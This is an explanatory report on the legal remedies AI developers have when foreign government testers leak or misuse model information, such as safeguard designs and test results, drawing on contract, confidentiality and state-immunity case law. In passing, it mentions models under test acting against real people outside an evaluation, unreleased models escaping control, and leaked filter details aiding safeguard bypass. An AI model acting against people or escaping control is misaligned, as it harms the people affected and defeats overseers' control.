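# Legal recourse for AI developers when foreign government testers leak or misuse model information

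## What government testers are given and how it can get out

Several governments run offices that test advanced AI models, often before the companies that built them release them. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for ways around the companies' safeguards. To do this, they need material that companies otherwise keep secret. Most of the leading developers are American and one of the main testers is British, so American companies now give a foreign government material they would never show a competitor. If that government leaks the material, publishes it or uses it for another purpose, the developer's legal recourse is a fairly new question, which lawyers have to answer using older law on contracts, secrets and suits against states.

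In this report, the testing body is the office that does the testing, and the testing state is the country it belongs to (or the European Union). The home state is the developer's country. Model information means anything non-public about a model, whether the tester received it from the developer or produced it during the tests.

### What developers hand over

The simplest form of access, called black-box access, lets a tester type questions to a model and read its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, starting with black-box access. Each level sets how deeply testers can access the model and how much information they get about it. The levels are meant to match what the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can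 sign, means by "appropriate" access for outside evaluators.

AL1 is the lowest level, but it gives the tester more than its label, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. The tester can only send queries, though these can go to versions of the model that the public never sees: snapshots from different points in training, a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests, and the model with its input and output filters switched off. The tester also reads the model's raw reasoning. The developer provides the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), the topics it left out of the training data, assurances about internal test results, and figures for how well the safety filters perform. It also discloses the architecture of those filters and the logic of refusals, which are about as sensitive as anything a developer writes down.

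At AL2 the tester can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on data the tester chooses. The tester can also see the scores that the filters assign and the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. These probabilities help measure what the model can do, but an evaluator can also use them to infer the model's size and internal design, which the developer may never have disclosed.

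AL3 lets the tester view and change the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. The tester also receives full internal test reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data, the thresholds at which filters trigger, and the company's rules on which employees can access what. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with this level of access as of January 2026.

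None of the levels requires a developer to hand over the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Even at AL3, the tester can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or can work at the developer's premises. But deep access makes it easier to reconstruct parts of a model from the outside, possibly including weights.

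Outside evaluators often get only black-box access and limited information. Charnock and colleagues class AL2 as the state of the art, a step beyond accepted practice. At least two companies have given British and American government testers more than the usual access and information. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British testing body, acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily given it non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues list what the two companies supplied to AISI and its American counterpart: several versions of their safety filters, details of safeguard architecture, documented vulnerabilities, content policy information and filter scores. The testers often have little time with a model. AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5,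 although the Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A short window limits what testers can find, but it does less to protect secrecy because copied documents remain after a tester's account on the developer's server expires.

The harm from a leak depends on what leaks. A competitor could copy a developer's methods for choosing training data, or its scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks). The developer's loss would then be commercial, which courts have long experience valuing. Details of a safety filter could be of some use to a competitor, but they would be more useful to someone trying to get past the filter. Transcripts of internal tests can be hazardous in themselves, for instance if they discuss specific pathogens. It is much less clear how a court would value harm of that sort, or that the developer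 would suffer most of it.

Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak information, and they argue that developers can manage the risk with precautions that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire, logs of who opened which file, supervised reading rooms and nondisclosure agreements. They also note that people who evaluate several companies' models may unintentionally carry know-how from one company to the next. That seems a real possibility in Britain. The AI Security Institute's technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people who came from a developer may well go back to one.

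Their optimism is reasonable for the technical precautions, which work the same way whoever the evaluator is. It is harder to justify for the nondisclosure agreement. Their argument covers private firms and government institutes alike, but a foreign state's promise of secrecy is not equivalent to one from a private firm, which a court can order to pay for a breach.

### The bodies that do the testing

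The three most important testing bodies are AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Each is part of a larger body and is not a separate legal person, so a developer with a grievance would have to sue the larger body.

| Testing body | Legal status | Testing | Likely defendant in a claim for money |
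|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (United Kingdom) | Part of the Cabinet Office, a government department | Voluntary | The Cabinet Office |
| CAISI (United States) | Unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | Voluntary | The United States |
| AI Office (European Union) | Part of the European Commission | Compulsory where the Commission uses its powers under the AI Act | The European Union, represented by the Commission |

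The defendants in the last column follow from the general rules for claiming money from each government. Another type of claim, such as one to force an agency to withhold a document, may have a different defendant.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, published on 22 July, lists AISI among the responsibilities that move to the Cabinet Office. AISI's own website still described it as a directorate of the science department in October 2026, but by November its page on GOV.UK, the government's main website, placed it in the Cabinet Office.

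According to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), the government told a parliamentary committee in September that it had not yet settled where a small number of the old department's policy areas and corporate functions would go. Nothing suggests that AISI was among them. But a developer whose agreement dates from before July made it with a department that no longer does this work, and would be wise to get written confirmation that the Cabinet Office has taken on the obligations.

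CAISI's name and legal basis are less settled. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its 2026 agreements use the name CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that its responsibilities, including the voluntary agreements with developers, have no basis in statute. A secretary of commerce can therefore redirect it without asking Congress.

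On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, assess them further afterwards, and conduct joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose partnerships date from 2024, continue under what a spokesperson called "updated MOUs" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, is a written statement of what two parties intend to do, and may or may not be legally binding.

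The May agreements support testing in classified environments. Classified networks are normally cut off from outside servers, so testing there may well require a copy of the model inside the government's systems, which would remove the main technical protection for the weights. Evaluators "from across government" may also take part, with regular feedback through a group of officials called the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Security Agency among the taskforce's agencies. The National Security Agency gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American networks.

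More people may have gained access to developers' information since then. The administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to two White House officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed an account in The Information. A month later, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither report concerns a leak. But if a developer gave its model to the center in May, when it was dealing with a standards agency, the people holding its results may have been answering to the White House by autumn. A British or French developer would have more reason to object to this than an American one.

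### Three ways for information to get out

In a hypothetical case, an American developer gives AISI an unreleased model, a document explaining how its safeguard filter works, and the results of its internal tests. An official then passes the filter document to a competitor. A journalist requests the test results under freedom-of-information law, which gives the public a right to documents that public bodies hold, subject to exemptions. Another British agency obtains the results and uses them for its own purposes, perhaps to decide whether to buy the developer's product or to plan an operation.

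The official's disclosure was an unauthorised leak because it broke the testing body's own rules. The government will probably agree that it should not have happened, so the dispute will be over who pays and whether the state is responsible for an employee who acted against instructions. The same information could also get out if an official left a laptop on a train or a hacker broke into AISI's servers, though the degree of fault would differ.

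The journalist's request could lead to a release required by law, even if nobody at AISI did anything wrong. If no exemption covers the test results, officials must hand them over, whatever they promised the developer. The developer's best chance is to argue before the release that an exemption applies, because afterwards there may be nobody to hold responsible.

The other agency uses the results for a purpose the developer did not agree to. The results never leave the government, so the developer may never find out. Whether anyone has done wrong depends on what the developer agreed to, and on whether it dealt with AISI alone or with the British government as a whole. If AISI's agreement were as broad as CAISI's, which includes evaluators from across government, the agency might be within its rights. This is probably the hardest of the three exposures to prove, and the one a government has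 the least reason to consider an injury.

It is uncertain whether any government AI tester has leaked a developer's material. News coverage does not appear to include such a leak or a lawsuit over one. The best-known mishap at a testing body was of a different kind. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how models under test acted against real people outside the evaluation, in an episode AISI identified in July 2026. The lack of press reports is weak evidence that no leak has occurred, because a developer that wants to keep its customers calm and a testing body that wants to keep its access would both prefer to settle a leak privately. Misuse inside a government might also never come to light.

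### The legal ideas involved

A contract generally binds only the parties who made it. If the Cabinet Office contracted to keep the filter document secret and broke that promise, the developer can sue it for breach, but cannot sue the competitor in contract because the competitor was not a party to the agreement.

Breach of confidence, a claim in English law and in legal systems that grew out of it, fills part of that gap. The developer must show that the information was confidential, that a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have understood the duty to keep it confidential, and that the recipient used or disclosed it without permission. The claim does not require a contract. The developer can also bring it against a competitor who knows that the information came from someone with no right to pass it on.

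A trade secret is information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The filter document probably qualifies. Internal test results are harder to classify, since results that merely embarrass a developer may have no commercial value that depends on secrecy. Even a weak nondisclosure agreement helps show reasonable steps, because a developer that gave its document to a foreign government without conditions would struggle to prove that it had tried to protect the secret. Once the information becomes generally known, it is no longer a trade secret, although the developer may still have a claim against whoever disclosed it.

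State immunity, also called sovereign immunity, mainly affects where a developer can sue, not whether it has been wronged. One country's courts cannot hear a claim against another country unless an exception applies. The most important exceptions for AI testing are waiver, where the state has consented to the suit, and commercial activity, which covers acts of a kind that private parties also perform in trade. If the developer in the example sues in California, the British government can plead immunity, and a judge may have to decide whether testing an AI model is more like a consultant's audit or police work. If the developer sues in London, the government cannot plead state immunity, because the rule protects states only from other countries' courts. The claim would instead be subject to any limits British law places on suits against the British government.

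## Four views on whether the law makes foreign testing acceptable

Hardly anyone has argued in public about whether a developer could get compensation from a foreign government that leaked its secrets. But governments, companies, researchers and campaigners have argued plenty about foreign testing in general, and their words and actions imply four answers to the legal question. Some rely on the testing state's own law to protect the developer. Others would test models at home and send only the results abroad. Security researchers focus on limiting what a tester could leak, since no court can make published information secret again. Transparency campaigners think testers already keep too much from the public.

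### Relying on the testing state's law

British and EU practice both assume that the testing state's law protects developers well enough, though neither Britain nor the EU seems to have defended this assumption at length. The EU AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model and requires officials who receive confidential information to protect it. Britain asks developers to volunteer, and they do. On 6 October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported on voluntary work with AISI and CAISI, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

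The case for trusting this arrangement is stronger than it may appear to developers in California. A government cannot plead state immunity in its own courts. British and EU judges are independent of the officials whose conduct they review, and companies regularly sue both governments and sometimes win. Freedom-of-information laws contain exemptions for trade secrets and commercially sensitive material. An official who leaks can lose their career and in some cases may face prosecution. Foreign drug companies have given medicines regulators their manufacturing details under protections of this kind for decades.

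Testers also have their own reasons to be careful. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that in 2023, while British officials were working out what early access to models would mean, they asked the leading developers for the weights. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request. Officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake and decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, makes the general point that if an institute mishandles proprietary information or shares it too widely, companies that are free to withhold information may start to do so. On this view, the law is needed only in the rare cases where self-interest doesn't keep testers careful.

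A tester's interest in keeping its access protects developers less in some settings than in others. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that under a purely voluntary regime it is hard for the institute to avoid needing the companies' goodwill. The EU AI Office needs that goodwill less because the Commission can compel access, so developers have to rely more on EU law for protection. The need for goodwill also does little to prevent accidental leaks, and it doesn't restrain another agency that obtains AISI's results, since that agency has no access of its own to lose.

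The comparison with medicines is imperfect too. A drug company usually still has patent protection if its data leak, whereas secrecy is the only protection for much of what makes an AI model valuable.

The developers handed over details of their safeguards but refused to hand over the weights, which suggests that they share only information whose loss they could survive. Their cooperation is therefore not proof that they trust British law. TIME reports that the companies refused because they feared that if one government got the weights, many others would expect them, including undemocratic ones, and because they had spent millions of dollars on keeping hostile actors from stealing their models. Even a perfect remedy in the English courts would not have addressed either concern.

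### Testing at home and sending only the results

In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and formerly Britain's deputy prime minister, told Politico that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. He said Meta's "principal relationship is with the U.S. AI Safety Institute", which later became CAISI. At about the same time, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

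Both objections were practical. Clegg's was about duplicated effort and did not mention leaks or lawsuits. The US government has given other reasons. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until it had tested them itself. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official added that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

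No developer appears to have said publicly that it avoids foreign testers because it could not sue them. That may only be because companies keep their lawyers' advice private. A developer that wants to sell to the British government also has little to gain from saying publicly that it distrusts British courts.

The legal argument is still worth making because it is strong. Developers replace their leading models every few months, and a lawsuit against a government can take years. By the time a court rules for the developer, attackers may have used the leaked filter design throughout the filter's time in service, and a competitor may have built the leaked training method into its own products. The developer must then put a figure on the loss. If state immunity keeps the case out of its home courts, it must sue abroad, against a state that can change the rules for such lawsuits. Voters in that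 state have no particular reason to mind if an American company goes uncompensated. At home, the developer has legislators who care about its jobs and taxes, and officials it deals with on many other matters.

American developers would not need a new institution either. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that five major American developers already have agreements giving the government access to models before release. Developers may also not be free to share models with foreign governments. The US government has an unpublished framework for reviewing advanced models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists whether it rules out such sharing among the unknowns.

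This argument's weak point is its assumption that a developer is safer with its own government. A developer can sue the United States for money only where Congress has consented to such suits, and other parts of the government, including an intelligence agency, are also involved in CAISI's testing. An American developer might well prefer to be exposed to its own government, but it would still be exposed. Nor does every company have an obvious home government. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company.

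Sending only the results abroad only partly solves the problem, because the results are also model information. Thurnherr sorts the information held by the British and American institutes by how freely they should share it with an international network of similar institutes. The most sensitive group, which they should not share by default, includes pre-release test results for models that are still unreleased, weights, proprietary datasets, access to unreleased models, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. Thurnherr allows for sharing such material bilaterally with specific trusted allies. Once a model is released, its pre-release test results move to a grey area, where whether to share them depends largely on how detailed they are.

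Hurel and colleagues' risk ratings support this. They consider evaluation data and results among the least risky things to share overall, but they rate the risk of accidental exposure as high and the risk that the material helps someone bypass a model's safeguards as medium.

A one-page summary could probably be sent abroad safely, but a foreign government that receives only a summary has to trust it, and much of the value of a second tester lies in checking the first. When Anthropic did not submit a model to AISI in September 2026, people in Britain feared that only Washington would review advanced AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). American developers would lose something too. In January 2025 AISI had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, so an American developer that tested only at home would have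 given up the better-funded tester.

### Limiting what testers receive

A court can award damages or forbid further use of a document, but it cannot erase what people have already learned from it. In February 2023, Meta distributed a model called LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors made worse by inadequate protection. Meta had chosen the recipients and presumably had a claim against whoever broke the terms, but it could not get the copies back.

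Security researchers recommend spending less effort on remedies and more on what testers receive and how they receive it. The RUSI paper came out of three workshops held between October and December 2025 and reflects the views of 39 experts from AI developers, evaluators, government and elsewhere. Google supported the project. The paper covers evaluation companies and independent researchers and expressly excludes government regulators, so applying it to a body like AISI extends it beyond the cases it covers.

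The paper names seven risks. An outsider might steal a working copy of the model, or learn enough about how the developer built it to make a similar one. Someone might tamper with the model or find ways past its safeguards. Material might get out by accident, an attacker might steal a tester's login details, or a tester's access might outlast the evaluation. For every risk except tampering, the authors recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls, of which these are examples:

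| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Secure hardware for working with the weights; systems that block copying out | Logs of each session; security screening of staff | Intellectual property clauses; a duty to destroy data |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving the system | Security training | A duty to report incidents |
| Access that outlasts the evaluation | Login details that expire automatically | Regular checks on who still has access | A fixed end date |

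Hurel and colleagues also say who should be responsible for each control, which may be the most useful part of the paper for a developer dealing with a foreign state. They assign every technical control to the developer alone and make every contractual control a joint responsibility. An American company can therefore set AISI's logins to expire without trusting the British government, but a promise to destroy data protects the company only to the extent that it can enforce that promise.

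Hurel and colleagues first recommend that security concerns should not impede evaluations that matter for safety. They want developers and evaluators to agree on a common set of access levels, preferably something like the AL1 to AL3 scale, and on standards for granting, monitoring and ending access. They also want the industry to share information about security incidents and to revise the risk ratings as evidence comes in. One of their suggestions for contracts, liability waivers or "safe harbour" terms for good-faith researchers, would reduce developers' legal recourse.

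Charnock and colleagues, whose remote interfaces, expiring accounts, access logs and supervised reading rooms are similar precautions, propose some others:

- each tester sees only what the task requires, and no one person controls every step;
- the developer encrypts the files it sends and redacts whatever the results do not depend on;
- only evaluators with strong security receive the most hazardous reports, such as those on biology.

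They also suggest that a developer nervous about releasing documents could offer deeper access to the model instead, which would still improve the tests and which the developer can control more easily. They think cryptographic tools are still too slow and cumbersome for reliable use at scale, though these tools may one day let testers check facts about a model without seeing the underlying data.

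Limiting what testers receive also limits what they can find, and at some point the restrictions that make a leak harmless also make the test uninformative. Black-box testing has proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input). Charnock and colleagues do not think that extensive documentation or a longer evaluation can fully substitute for deep access.

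Government testers may also refuse the precautions. British officials did not want company employees watching their tests, partly because some researchers worried that a company could then adjust its model to pass. Under a compromise reported by TIME, the companies would keep no logs of AISI's tests on their servers and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. Later agreements may differ, but both groups of researchers recommend session logs, and AISI had a reasonable objection to them. The compromise would also hurt a developer in court, because without logs or names it would struggle to show that a leak came from AISI and not from its own staff.

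The developer's precautions also cannot cover what the testers write themselves. If AISI finds a way round a safety filter and describes it in a report, that report is stored on a British government computer. The developer cannot make it expire, and British law governs who may read it. Even a very cautious developer therefore depends on the testing state's law to protect some of its most damaging information.

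### Publishing more

The other three views treat disclosure as the harm to avoid, but advocates of transparency see a greater harm in how little the public learns from the tests.

A letter to the US Senate from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) calls for transparent, independent and mandatory evaluations of advanced models. Other signatories include Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. They complain that AI companies have not been fully open about unreleased models escaping control, and that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow their own safety commitments. They argue that under voluntary disclosure, companies decide how much to reveal.

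Others object to the secrecy of the US government's review framework. More than two dozen organisations from left and right have asked the White House to publish it (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*), and Democrats have also pressed the White House on it (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds the commercial complaint that the big companies have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out.

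Publishing a set of rules would do developers little harm. Publishing test results is a harder demand, but the advocates have a good case against AISI on this point. According to TIME, the institute often does not disclose what it found or whether the company acted on it, citing security and intellectual property. The British public has put £100 million into the institute and often cannot tell whether a particular test made a model safer. Confidentiality spares the developer embarrassment and protects the tester's access, so neither has much incentive to insist on publication. A finding that a model could help someone make a weapon also seems different from a training method, because the people at risk have at least some claim to know about it.

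People with this view would want some of a developer's claims to fail. If an AISI official told a newspaper that a company had released a model despite a serious warning, many campaigners would consider it whistleblowing, though the company would call it a breach of confidence. English courts accept that the public interest can sometimes justify disclosing confidential information.

Publishing more raises two serious difficulties. The first is that some results are dangerous in themselves. Thurnherr notes that even leaked scores could guide a malicious actor towards research it would not otherwise have thought promising. The usual answer is to publish the findings and withhold the methods. This is sensible, but it leads to the second difficulty, which is that somebody has to decide what counts as a finding and what counts as a method.

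The other difficulty is that a company that volunteers its model and then reads an unflattering report about it in the press may not volunteer the next one. ARI avoids this problem by asking for mandatory testing, which the US Congress could impose on American companies. Britain has much less power over them. If a foreign tester relies on volunteers, more publicity may well reduce its access, and the public could end up knowing less than before. The EU is better placed to demand both access and publicity because it can make testing a condition of selling in its market.

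### The questions that divide the views

These views differ on seven questions. For each view, the table shows which answers must be true for it to be right about foreign testing. "Either" means that the view could be right whether the answer is yes or no.

| Question | Relying on the testing state's law | Testing at home | Limiting what testers receive | Publishing more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a nondisclosure agreement bind a government? | Yes, unless a statute does the same job | No, or too weakly to matter | Either | Not if it blocks safety findings |
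| Can a developer sue a foreign state in its own country's courts? | Either | No | Either | Either |
| Can a developer win in the testing state's courts? | Yes | No, or too late to help | Either | Not if disclosure served the public |
| Can freedom-of-information requests expose what testers hold? | No | Yes | No, for reports the testers write | Yes |
| Do statutory secrecy duties make up for weak contracts? | Yes, if contracts are weak | No | Either | Not if they silence officials who report dangers |
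| Do claims against individuals and contractors, treaty claims or compensation from the home state fill the gaps? | Either | No | Either | Not if they punish whistleblowers |
| Does refusing or withdrawing access work as a remedy? | Either, though a yes keeps testers careful | Yes | Yes, at least for part of the material | No |

The legal case for testing at home depends on the most conditions. A good remedy in any of the first six rows would weaken it, and even if all six fail, its supporters still have to show that the home government is the safer recipient. Relying on the testing state's law requires far fewer conditions. It can work even if the contract is weak and the courts at home are closed, provided that judges in London or Luxembourg will enforce some duty of secrecy and that freedom-of-information exemptions hold.

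People who want to limit what testers receive never expected much from lawsuits, so they have little reason to worry about them. They have more reason to worry about freedom-of-information law, because it applies to documents the developer does not control. The last row matters most to advocates of publication. If a developer can punish an unwelcome report by withholding its next model, a legal right to see test results may reduce the number of results available to the public.

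## Does a nondisclosure agreement bind a government?

Governments can bind themselves to keep a company's secrets, and a court has ordered the United States to pay damages for breaking such a promise. But many documents that look like promises of secrecy are not legally binding, and those that are usually have broad exceptions. This matters most to developers dealing with AISI and CAISI, which, unlike the EU AI Office, have to negotiate for access.

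### Memoranda and contracts

Britain has published memoranda of understanding with three leading developers, and none of them is a contract. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran AISI, signed the first in February 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) ends with the same wording. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is more detailed. It runs for 36 months and offers AISI "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models, but it isn't legally binding either.

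None of the three memoranda contains a confidentiality clause. The Google DeepMind memorandum comes closest because it requires shared data to be handled in line with privacy law, but this protects personal data, not the design of a safety filter. The OpenAI memorandum sets out plans for a new programme to share technical information with AISI, and for work to "deepen knowledge across government" about what models can do. This might alarm a developer worried about secrecy. Other governments use similar documents. The Australian Government (2026) describes its memorandum with Anthropic as a statement of "shared understanding and intent".

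English courts give effect to such wording. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), an English paper manufacturer and its American distributor had written that their arrangement was not a legal agreement. The House of Lords held that the arrangement was unenforceable, but the orders the manufacturer had accepted under it were binding contracts.

AISI and a developer could also supplement a memorandum with a binding nondisclosure agreement before each test, and the "without prejudice" wording allows this. But neither Britain nor the United States appears to have published its testing agreements. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a further research memorandum, including "shared access to data and ideas", but did not set out its terms. NIST likewise announced CAISI's May 2026 agreements without giving any secrecy terms.

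American agencies have a type of contract that suits this work, the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress created it in 1986 so that government laboratories could do joint research with companies, as the Court of Federal Claims explained in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States* (2008). The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but not money. CAISI has signed at least one, with a non-profit that develops software for secure computing, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Whether its agreements with model developers are also CRADAs does not seem to be public.

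Suppose the developer in the running example gave AISI its filter document under only a memorandum. If the official then passes the document to a competitor, the developer has no contract to sue on. It may still have a claim for breach of confidence, depending on the circumstances in which AISI received the document. The government's lawyers would probably reply that both sides had chosen not to create legal obligations. That reply seems weak, because a company can decline to promise future cooperation and still expect secrecy for what it has already handed over. But a developer would be unwise to rely on winning that argument.

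### Who has the power to sign

In the United States, a signed nondisclosure agreement is not enforceable as a contract if the official who signed it had no authority to bind the government.

In February 2005, inventor PJ Marx visited Fort Benning to show the Army a new type of bullet. He met Glenn Dean, the officer who set requirements for small arms at an infantry directorate, and the two signed a nondisclosure agreement. Marx explained his design and left fifty rounds behind. His company, Liberty Ammunition, later sued, arguing that two new Army rounds used what he had disclosed. The Federal Circuit denied the company any recovery in *Liberty Ammunition, Inc. v. United States* (2016). It rejected the patent claim on grounds unrelated to the agreement, and it held that the agreement did not bind the government because Dean lacked authority to sign it.

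The US government is liable for an official's promise only if the official actually had authority to make it, whereas a private company can often be liable if its employee merely appeared to have authority. The other party bears the risk of being wrong about the official's authority, even when the official was unaware of its limits. A court can infer authority that isn't written down if the official could not do the assigned job without it. Dean met company representatives almost every week but had signed fewer than five nondisclosure agreements in more than two years, and the Federal Circuit accepted this as evidence that he could do his job without signing any.

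Judge Pauline Newman dissented on this point. She thought Dean's position gave him enough authority, and called the government's stance "untenable as a matter of the integrity of government practice". Marx had asked Dean how the government received proprietary information and whether it had a standard agreement, and an Army engineer had told Marx that Dean was authorised to sign. It's hard not to sympathise with Marx, who put sensible questions to two people who had no power to give Dean the authority to sign.

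CAISI's leaders are in a stronger position than Dean. The commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, and it could hardly do that work without signing agreements. The risk is greater with evaluators who join from other agencies. If one of them signs an extra form to get a sensitive file, the form may not bind the government. A CRADA reduces the risk because a statute lets agencies authorise their laboratory directors to sign one.

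English law is slightly more favorable to the company. The Crown, meaning the British government as a legal party, can be liable if someone with actual authority gave the impression that the signatory was authorized to sign. But the Privy Council held in *Attorney-General for Ceylon v Silva* (1953) that officials cannot create that impression by vouching for themselves. A developer should therefore ask the Cabinet Office who may sign, rather than asking the AISI researcher who wants the document.

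It also matters whom the signatory represents. In the Google DeepMind memorandum, the science secretary acts "on behalf of the Crown". A binding contract in that form should survive a reorganisation like the one in July 2026. But the Crown includes other departments, so a promise not to disclose information to third parties might not stop AISI from giving test results to another part of government. The information could also reach CAISI, because the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* provides for the two institutes to exchange staff. A developer therefore wants a contract that binds the whole government but lets only a few named people receive the information.

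### Promises a government may break

In 1918 Britain was holding neutral ships in its ports. The British legation in Stockholm assured a Swedish shipping company that its steamer, the *Amphitrite*, could leave again if it arrived with a cargo of mostly approved goods. The ship made one voyage on those terms. On the next, the authorities refused to let it leave, and the owners sued for damages.

The shipowners lost in *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King* (1921). Mr Justice Rowlatt held that the government could not use a contract to restrict its future executive action in matters concerning the welfare of the state. He found that the legation had only stated what the government intended to do. But he accepted that the government must perform an ordinary commercial contract or pay damages like anybody else.

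It is unclear whether a testing agreement counts as commercial. AISI buys nothing from the developer and runs its tests to protect the public, which makes the agreement look less commercial. But companies routinely sign confidentiality agreements with each other, and having to pay damages would not stop the government from disclosing whatever it thought necessary.

Later judges have also read the rule more narrowly. In *Robertson v Minister of Pensions* (1949), Mr Justice Denning thought it protected the Crown only where the contract, properly read, allowed for it. The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Commissioners of Crown Lands v Page* (1960), where the Crown had requisitioned premises it had leased out. The court held that a private contract in general terms does not restrict powers the Crown holds for the public good. Specific wording about what AISI may do with test results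 would therefore give a developer a better chance than a general promise of confidentiality.

The *Amphitrite* rule should not help the government when the official passes the filter document to a competitor, because the official is not carrying out any policy. The rule would help more if ministers published a warning that a model could assist in making a weapon, or if an intelligence agency used the test results to plan an operation. This defence is strongest for misuse inside the government, which is already the hardest exposure to prove.

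The American equivalent seems less threatening. Under *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the government is not liable as a contractor for harm caused by its "public and general" acts, such as an embargo that delays a customer's goods. Leaking one company's document is unlikely to count as such an act.

Governments also write exceptions into the contract. A nondisclosure agreement with a public body normally allows disclosures that a court, a legislature or freedom-of-information law requires. A developer is unlikely to get these removed, since a contract cannot override a statute. The British government's standard purchasing terms go further, letting a department share a supplier's secrets in confidence with other central government bodies, and disclose them where it reasonably considers this necessary for its public functions. If AISI's agreements copied those terms, they would permit much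 of what a developer would call misuse.

### A company that won

Spectrum Sciences and Software, a small Florida company, supplied equipment that the US Air Force used to assemble bombs. The assembly conveyor could lift 4,000 pounds, too little for the heavier guided weapons the Air Force had begun to use. Spectrum worked out at its own expense how to adapt the design to lift 6,000 pounds, and improved the hoists, brakes and lighting. In October 2000 it signed a CRADA with the Air Force to develop and test these changes.

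The agreement had good secrecy terms. The Air Force could show Spectrum's information only to staff and contractors who needed it for the joint project and had signed confidentiality agreements. Each side had to consult the other before publishing anything. An appendix listed the improvements Spectrum had already made.

In late 2002 the Air Force decided to hold a competition for a new conveyor and staffed the team with people who had worked on the CRADA. One of them asked Spectrum for photographs without saying they were for a briefing on the competition. The engineer who wrote the specifications had orders not to look at anything Spectrum had produced, but he attended briefings about it. The Air Force then sent a draft of the specifications to Spectrum's competitors, in effect showing them that they could meet the new requirements without a radical redesign. One of those competitors won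 the contract in August 2003, when Spectrum's price was about 6% higher.

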